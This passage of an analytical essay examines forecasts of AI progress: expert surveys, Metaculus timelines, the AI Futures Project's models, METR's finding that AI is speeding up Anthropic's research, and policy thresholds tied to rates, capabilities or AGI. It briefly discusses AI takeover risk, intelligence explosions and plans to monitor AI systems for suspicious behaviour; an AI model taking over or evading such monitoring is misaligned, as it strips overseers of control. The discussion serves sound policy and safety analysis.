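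*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation across all the questions in the first survey came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts also fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament, described by Hadshar and the institute, in which 169 forecasters spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute. AI systems reached that standard in the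 summer of 2025. One surprise is little evidence of poor judgment, since events with a probability of 8.6% do happen. But the institute has since concluded, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) is one exception. It collected predictions of how far several benchmark scores would rise over only one year. Forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human score on RE-Bench, and by May a model had passed the median human expert on the five tasks it attempted. Some forecasters answered after OpenAI had announced strong results for its o3 model, which made them more optimistic.

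Far fewer people have made numerical forecasts of acceleration itself. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic that October was about 2 times. If Greenblatt meant the speed-up from all causes, his forecast was probably too low. If he meant only AI's contribution, the top of his range would fit METR's estimate, provided AI caused half of the speed-up.

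The pilot study's question is still open because its two-year period could start as late as the beginning of 2027. Measured in index points, Anthropic's pace in 2026 was perhaps three and a half times that of the whole frontier before April 2024. If a second year matched that pace, the result might be enough for the threefold acceleration that superforecasters gave an 8% chance. However, the pilot's baseline goes back to 2018, before the index data begin, and effective compute may not rise in step with the index.

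Forecasts of arrival are harder to score, but early evidence suggests that they were too early. A stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows that in December 2024 forecasters gave even odds that a system would complete the easier checklist by 11 December 2026. The question was still open in July 2026, when the median forecast was more than two years away. Some of the same people may well have underestimated benchmark scores and still expected a system to complete a list of tests too soon.

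### When the date moves one way and the rate another

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the median forecast date for the easier checklist moved 20 months later, from December 2026 to August 2028. Meanwhile, the public frontier on the ECI kept rising by about 14 points a year. Someone who followed only the date would have thought AI progress had stalled.

The median forecast date can move later without anybody becoming more pessimistic, because time passing without a result rules out the earlier dates. The December 2024 forecast gave a 25% chance of completion by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Interpolating between those points gives a little over a 40% chance of completion by late July 2026. If that part of the forecast is removed, the median of the remainder falls in the first half of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, which is slightly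 more optimistic than the old forecast implied. New people had joined the question in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact.

The easier checklist also has some peculiar requirements, including a video game from the 1980s and a particular Turing test contest. AI companies have little commercial reason to try a new model on either, so AI could improve steadily at coding and mathematics without anyone running these tests.

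The forecast for the harder checklist moved in the opposite direction. The user Anthony posted this question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in 2020. In October 2025, the median was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2028 to 2045. The median was September 2032 in a March 2026 copy preserved by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July. The overall shift of eight months is small compared with the middle half's range of almost 17 years. The medians for the two checklists are now about four years apart, compared with nearly ten in June 2022.

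In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both surveys also covered 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. The launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' views of the distant future much more than their expectations for particular tasks. A date decades away depends on so many guesses that a general change of mood can shift it by many years.

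Mowshowitz says many people have since shortened their timelines because of METR's findings about Anthropic. The July medians on Metaculus and the panel's 2050 date predate those findings.

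## How do forecasters get from a rate to a date?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. The group shortened its timelines after METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving. The forecasters added assumptions to turn METR's rate into a date.

If AI progresses at a constant rate, the time left until a milestone is the remaining distance divided by the rate. To use this rule, forecasters have to choose a milestone, estimate where it lies on some measured scale and project the rate. They also have to decide how much AI's help with AI research will change the rate.

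### Milestones other than AGI

None of the group's main milestones is simply AGI:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without any AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |
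| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The top two definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company that would keep its AI over its human engineers if forced to choose might still want both, so it could reach the Automated Coder milestone while people were better at parts of the job.

A Superhuman AI Researcher might be a poor lawyer or teacher, so it might not meet the definition of AGI as AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would go well beyond that definition. Reporting the date for either one as "the date of AGI" therefore changes the forecast by an unknown amount.

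### Placing a milestone on a scale

The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizon to forecast when Automated Coder would arrive. The group chose a horizon that such a system would need and worked out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method serviceable but admit it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less effective compute than the one before.

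Uncertainty about the required horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast date, as long as the horizon grows exponentially. Suppose that the 80% horizon is eight hours today and doubles every four months. It would reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, in 32 months and three working years in 38, so tripling the requirement delays the milestone by only about six months. But if no finite horizon is enough, the method gives no date.

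The forecast date also depends on whether a month is measured in calendar hours or working hours. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, a reader calculated that an 80% horizon doubling every 125 days would reach one month in February 2029. That date is consistent with a horizon of 1.5 hours in February 2026 and a calendar month of 720 hours. With a working month of about 167 hours, which is closer to how METR counts, the horizon would reach one month around June 2028.

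In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when the milestone will arrive. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend to the uplift expected of an Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast and the milestone needs a factor of 33, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. This method avoids guessing a horizon, but forecasters still have to guess what uplift counts as automation, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

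### How AI's help enters the calculation

The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, so researchers can test more ideas, although the tests still need computing power. In the second, AI automates "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn the right lessons from them. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The progress multiplier links the stages, because better AI raises it and a higher multiplier brings better AI sooner.

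Diminishing returns work against this loop. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software requires twice as much research as the last, and that the first takes 12 months. If each doubling also multiplies monthly research by 2.5, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, so progress accelerates. If it multiplies monthly research by only 1.6, they take 15 and 19 months, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

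Assumptions about this loop have greatly affected the group's dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. Much of the change came from assuming a smaller speed-up before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's findings in November suggested that the early speed-up was much larger than the model had assumed.

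### One rate, three futures

An invented example shows why today's rate does not determine next year's progress. Call the progress that a year used to bring an old-rate year, and suppose that AI now advances at exactly twice the old rate. Feedback can be represented by letting the rate double whenever AI has gained another D old-rate years:

rate = 2 × 2^(x ÷ D)

Here x is the progress since today, in old-rate years. A small D means strong feedback.

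| Feedback | Progress after one year | Progress after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 old-rate years | 4.0 |
| Rate doubles with every 8 old-rate years gained | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Rate doubles with every 2 old-rate years gained | 3.4 | No finite answer |

With strong feedback, the formula gives infinite progress after about 17 months. No real process could follow it that far, since computing power or good ideas would run short first. But the formula shows that a modest change in feedback can turn fast but steady progress into explosive progress.

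Weak feedback might not show up in the next year of data. At an old rate of 15 index points a year, 2.2 years' worth of progress is only 3 points more than 2.0 years' worth, which is about the error in one model's score. 3.4 years' worth would be 21 points more than 2.0, an obvious difference.

### The update of 10 November 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives a progress multiplier of 1.7 from these numbers. Two simple calculations agree with that figure. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and dividing 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67. If AI instead supplied 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The two results would differ more for a threefold speed-up,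 at 2.1 and 2.4.

A multiplier of at least 1.7 in November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of the group's August model. The new estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

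They tried several methods for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
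| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A forecast can arrive at a date as early as July or September 2027 without assuming that AI research speeds up any further. The straight-line method leaves out additional help from automation. Its early date comes from the faster recent trend and the group's estimate of how close current systems are to the milestone. If the group judged them to be further away, the date would be later.

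The methods are also more likely to agree than independent ones would be, because they all rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's data about itself. The productivity figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI led. An error shared by these sources could make several of the dates too early.

The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date, February 2027, because it includes further automation and usually starts with better research taste. In the median case, AI's taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026, though this is inferred from the model's settings, not measured. This result deserves extra caution. The forecasters ran the model with many combinations of plausible settings and discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate, which is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if one setting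 in the model is roughly right. But the model had given that estimate so little probability that its structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main findings.

The forecasters got later dates when they also required the multiplier to have been 1.2 in May 2026, because this discarded many runs in which it had risen even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. That rise is half a doubling, and could itself suggest very strong feedback. If Anthropic gained about one year of progress at the old rate in those six months, the multiplier was doubling with about every two such years.

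It is also unclear whether Anthropic's overall pace rose during those six months. METR's figure of 1.9 is the slope of one line through the scores since October 2025, so it averages the whole year. METR thinks that other causes mattered more at first and AI mattered more later. If AI's contribution only replaced that of the fading causes, its multiplier could have risen quickly while Anthropic's overall pace stayed the same. The case for strong feedback therefore depends on how METR divided the speed-up between AI and other causes, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that division.

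### Does the acceleration compound?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, published her interpretation of it the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. By her estimate, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, in line with the earlier figure of 2.7. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

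Cotra also assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress grows only with the square root of effective labor. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. After several months of faster progress, researchers would have used up more of the easy ideas, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

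Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is only modest support for it. The staff reports came from informal polls, and her estimate would be smaller if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suggested.

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her own account of diminishing returns shows how the acceleration could fade. If AI's uplift stayed at 10 while ideas became harder to find, progress would slow. The uplift has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace, and grow faster still for the pace to rise.

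Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He finds only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second conclusion requires a strong feedback loop even when computing power stays fixed, and he examines each link:

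- Better models supplied much more research labor than he had expected.
- More labor roughly doubled the pace without computing power becoming a bottleneck. This counts against the view that such a bottleneck is severe from the start, but it could still appear later.
- A given amount of research produced somewhat more progress than he had expected, because developers found productive new methods such as reinforcement learning.

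METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so the evidence on the second link is weaker than Davidson suggests if computing power for experiments grew unusually fast. Davidson adds that some new methods might work only in larger training runs, in which case computing power would be a limit however many ideas AI produces. His third point implies that anyone who doubts that AI labor caused the speed-up must explain it another way, perhaps by concluding that research has become more productive, which would also strengthen the loop.

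Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate its own development (Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano's forecast as a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

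That forecast gives a 1 in 3 chance of arrival within the year, so a longer wait is twice as likely. If the chance were 1 in 3 every year, the median arrival date would be about 20 months away. Christiano has also said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the risk of an AI takeover would be like a coin flip. That comparison is about what happens after AI becomes very powerful, not when that will be.

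Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. It quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who thought METR's public report was "missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs much more and better concrete evidence, so her extrapolation is a reason for concern rather than a confident forecast.

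Patel's forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) is useful because it gives separate dates for separate milestones. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The 2030 date relies on automated research producing many years of progress in one year, so he could be right about the research milestone and still be several years too early about the broader one.

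### The case for a one-time change

Critics of the feedback forecasts mostly argue that progress sped up once and has stayed at the new, faster rate.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to METR's findings by arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and then stayed about the same. Anthropic's slope showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. The later change might simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted after OpenAI did. People did not attribute OpenAI's change to coding agents, because the agents available in 2024 were too weak.

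This explanation fits the public scores fairly well. A flaw in the index is less likely, because it would affect both companies at the same score, and OpenAI's trend changed slope at around 130 while Anthropic's did at around 147. But Anthropic had been selling reasoning models since February 2025, so the first explanation works only if the company scaled up their training considerably later than it adopted the method. The public scores can't show whether that happened.

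In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, host Luisa Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a batch of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against a one-time jump as the explanation, but a weaker one against a new training method that developers can spend more on every year. A developer can multiply a small training budget tenfold much more easily than a large one, so such a method may speed up progress for only a couple of years.

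In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons across the industry would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. But its median forecast put AGI about three years away, so a forecaster can believe a speed-up is temporary and still expect AGI soon.

The trend may also have both jumped and changed slope lastingly. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this fit the data quite well. METR's own analysis is evidence only against a jump with no later change in slope. A milestone eight years away at the old rate would take 4.9 years at 1.63 times that rate, compared with 4.2 years at METR's 1.9 times.

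### Dates from work inside AI companies

Naam disputes the dates on different grounds. His figures for real tasks at OpenAI and Google are far below the benchmark projections, and he thinks the gap is growing. The tasks come from AI companies' own work, so they are directly relevant to whether AI can automate AI research.

The starting horizon and the doubling time can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a forecaster chooses an 80% horizon of one working month as the milestone. If the horizon on METR's longer tasks is now about eight hours and doubles every four months, AI reaches the milestone in spring 2028. Starting instead from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the same doubling time, moves the date to late 2029. If the horizon on real work also doubles only every eight months, the date becomes late 2032.

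After correcting for how well the companies' employees know their own work, a gap of about threefold remains at OpenAI, which would delay the milestone by only six or seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had separately estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing rapidly. The most important disagreement is therefore whether AI is improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, and Naam's evidence that it is covers only a few months.

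Redwood Research also found that horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI could therefore automate some parts of research very quickly and others slowly. This may explain two results that seem to conflict. According to Naam, *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, yet METR's findings put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if AI becomes useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. In that case, forecasters who wait for long horizons before predicting a speed-up will predict it too late.

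### Which assumption moves the date most

The table adds a distance to the invented example. It shows how many years AI takes to reach a milestone, depending on how many years of progress at the old rate it still needs. In the "one-time jump" column, the recent gain is over and progress returns to the old rate. The other columns start at twice the old rate.

| Progress still needed | One-time jump | Rate stays doubled | Rate doubles with every 8 old-rate years gained | Rate doubles with every 2 |
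|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 old-rate years | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 8 old-rate years | 8 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 16 old-rate years | 16 | 8 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Without feedback, the milestone's place on the scale has the largest effect on the forecast date. Moving the milestone from 2 to 16 years away at the old rate lengthens the wait from one year to eight. With strong feedback, the same move adds less than nine months, because AI advances so quickly over the last stretch.

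The strength of feedback matters most for a distant milestone such as superintelligence. If the milestone is 16 years away at the old rate, stronger feedback cuts the wait from eight years to less than a year and a half. If it is two years away at the old rate, stronger feedback shortens the wait by less than four months. If the AI Futures Project is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher is that close, the date it arrives depends much more on the current rate and how far away the milestone is than on any future intelligence explosion.

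Uncertainty about the current rate has a smaller but more consistent effect. METR would not be surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times instead of 2. In the three right-hand columns, starting at 1.3 would make every wait about 54% longer, and starting at 3 would make every wait a third shorter.

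## Should policy be tied to a rate or to an arrival?

A forecaster can give a range of dates, but someone writing a rule has to decide when it applies. Lawmakers and AI companies have considered tying rules to the rate of progress, to the arrival of AGI or a similar milestone, and to particular dangerous skills.

### How soon a rule goes out of date

The most practical use of a rate is to estimate how far models will advance before a rule takes effect. Suppose lawmakers write a rule with today's best models in mind, and it takes effect 18 months later. At 15 ECI points a year, close to the public frontier's pace since 2024, the best models will have gained about 22 points by then. At 29 points a year, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic if the two indices are comparable, they will have gained about 44.

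| Time between writing a rule and applying it | Gain at 15 points a year | Gain at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| 18 months | 22.5 | 43.5 |
| 3 years | 45 | 87 |

Even at the slower rate, lawmakers are like people who have seen only GPT-4 and are writing rules for GPT-5, which is 24 points higher. As a rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, so a one-hour horizon would grow to about 23 hours at the slower rate and to more than 400 at the faster one, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the data behind the rule of thumb. If progress runs at 29 points a year, lawmakers would have to bring the rule into force in about nine months to keep the gap at 22 points.

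A rule that covers only models above a fixed amount of training computation also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. By Ho and colleagues' main estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or almost 15-fold in 18 months. If the rule takes 18 months to apply, a developer could by then build a model as capable as the ones lawmakers were worried about with about a fifteenth of the computation, and the rule would not cover it.

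Rates also help in deciding how often to review a rule. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025 as an annual publication. Its leaders soon decided that a year was too long to wait and issued an early update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had meanwhile risen from about 5% to about 25%. They describe progress as quick and steady, so an annual report can fall behind even if progress doesn't accelerate.

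One remedy is to schedule reviews by capability. A review after every 10 points on the index would come every eight months at the slower rate and every four months at the faster one. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this is slow for a company that releases a model every two months. Anthropic also plans to publish an update when a new model changes its assessment of the risks.

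None of these calculations requires a definition of AGI. They also show why a faster rate should matter even to people who don't worry about AI improving itself. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a burst of progress shortens the time left to deal with every other risk, from lost jobs to authoritarian misuse.

### Dangers that depend on one skill

A model that can break into a well-defended company network is dangerous whether its developer took one year or ten to build it, and whether or not it can also do most people's jobs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this danger. The model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and it crosses the threshold if it completes the attack even once. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

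They then estimate the damage such a model could do:

expected harm = attempted attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

This formula includes neither the rate of AI progress nor AGI. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act take a similar approach by requiring developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

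Tests for single skills also have gaps. For biological weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry about models that help people with limited training. But Anterola and colleagues found no shared test that covers the whole process from planning to release, and therefore declined to set a threshold. A regulator who relied only on such tests would be unprepared for dangers that nobody yet knew how to test for.

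### Thresholds written as speeds

AI that speeds up AI research is harder to handle with a list of skills, because the main harm is that everything else happens sooner. The three companies have therefore written thresholds about the pace of progress itself, which Anterola and colleagues compare:

| Company and document | Speed-up required | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) | 2 times | About a year | Plausibly a substantial cause |
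| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | 5 times the pace of 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Not stated | The model has been used to speed up development |

In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it could defend almost any reading of its threshold.

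Anterola and colleagues want one test that all three companies could accept and an outsider could check. They compare thresholds by the extra progress each implies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the old rate for a year, which gives two years of progress, one more than usual. OpenAI's is five times the old rate for "several months". If that means three months, it gives 15 months of progress, which is also a year more than usual, so the two thresholds are equal on this measure. The researchers propose OpenAI's as the common minimum because crossing it takes more advanced AI, so no company would have to accept a test stricter than its existing policy.

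To apply the test, an auditor compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

speed-up = (points gained ÷ years between the two models) ÷ baseline rate

Anterola and colleagues try this on Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos scored 161, up from Claude Opus 4.5's 145 some 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline, the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year. The speed-up is therefore 2.7, well short of 5.

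The baseline has to come from a fixed period. Suppose that the rate rises by half every year, from 10 points to 15, then 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6. The speed-up over the previous year is always 1.5, so it would never reach a threshold set higher than that, even though the rate in the fifth year is more than five times the rate in the first. Anterola and colleagues suggest using either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone as the baseline, and the choice matters a good deal. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, so a rate of 29 is a speed-up of 3.5 over the earlier pace but only 1.9 over the later one.

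The comparison of extra progress obscures a flaw in the proposal. A company that doubled its pace for five years would be five years ahead of the old trend without ever reaching a speed-up of 5. An auditor could avoid this problem by counting the extra progress directly. By that count, Mythos Preview was about 10 points above the baseline trend, or seven months of extra progress in a little over four months. However, Anterola and colleagues describe their threshold as a minimum and let companies set stricter ones.

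### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to 2. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

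The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about half an index point a year. A single model's score can be off by about 3 points, so no one could have settled the question from the scores alone.

The next estimates did not settle the question either. The Opus 5.5 card in September estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and METR published estimates of 1.9 from the index and about 2 overall. Cotra read that assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

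Her reading depends on the baseline for the current pace. She takes the policy to require twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and METR's overall estimate is right at that threshold. But Anthropic also compares its pace with what it would expect today without much help from AI. METR estimates this ratio, called the progress multiplier, at only about 1.7. If the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, Anthropic was below the threshold in October by METR's central estimates.

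The question of cause is easier than the question of size, because the policy requires only that AI is plausibly behind a substantial part of the doubling. METR's 80% meets that requirement, and Tadepalli's figure of somewhat less than half arguably would too.

On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus, quoted by Zinner, that it had determined it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling.

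Allowing for expectations is sensible. A benchmark trend changes only after the research behind the new models is done, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not named the future models or said how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Its forecasts for those models were among the material it removed from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish had promised, in the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that the company's own analysis would cover where it stands against the policy.

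Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, its plans for that point include recording all critical AI-development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing models more systematically for hidden problems. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz considers the plans too flexible to count as commitments, and criticises version 3.0 of the policy for not requiring models to pass any check before release.

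### AGI as a trigger

The best-known rule tied to the arrival of AGI is in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor. The original agreement excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025, the two companies announced a revised agreement that requires a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration that AGI has arrived. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel does so, but its rights to OpenAI's models now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.

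The revision addresses two weaknesses of AGI as a trigger. The party declaring AGI could gain from the declaration, so the companies brought in a panel. People can also dispute whether AGI has arrived, so for the models themselves the companies replaced its arrival with a calendar date.

A panel would still need a definition of AGI. Greg Brockman, Forrester and ARC Prize all looked at GPT-6 Astra and disagreed about whether it was AGI. Three experts with those views would disagree because their definitions differ, and more test results would not settle the disagreement.

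Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more broadly in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability brings sudden effects on the world. They argue that the effects come as businesses and institutions adopt a technology over decades, so a government would not learn what to do from a company's announcement of AGI. They contrast this with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and immediately changed what states could do.

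This is a strong argument against writing "AGI" into a law. Lawmakers can watch employment if they are worried about unemployment, or test models for hacking ability if they are worried about that. The argument is weaker for AI research itself, where any sudden change is more likely to start, because an AI company can use its models to develop the next one without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

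Anthropic's policy already contains an arrival trigger of this narrower kind. The company's threshold is also met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is much more specific than AGI and doesn't require agreement about the nature of intelligence. It is still hard to test, since no company is likely to replace its whole research staff as an experiment. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, that model doesn't seem close to meeting this condition.

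### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed controlling the rate directly, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and companies to agree on limits, and governments to coordinate with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

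Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported that month, and his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. There is a reasonable case for this approach. Slower progress delays new medicines as well as new dangers, and a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. A government that limits the rate would also be regulating a quantity that METR can only estimate to be between 1.3 and 3 times its old value.

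Amodei accepts part of that case. He continues to reject a full halt, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the earlier essay into principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the two that bear most directly on the rate:

- After a company trains a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
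- Regulators could block a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. METR's findings support him. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so a cap on that growth would have missed the change.

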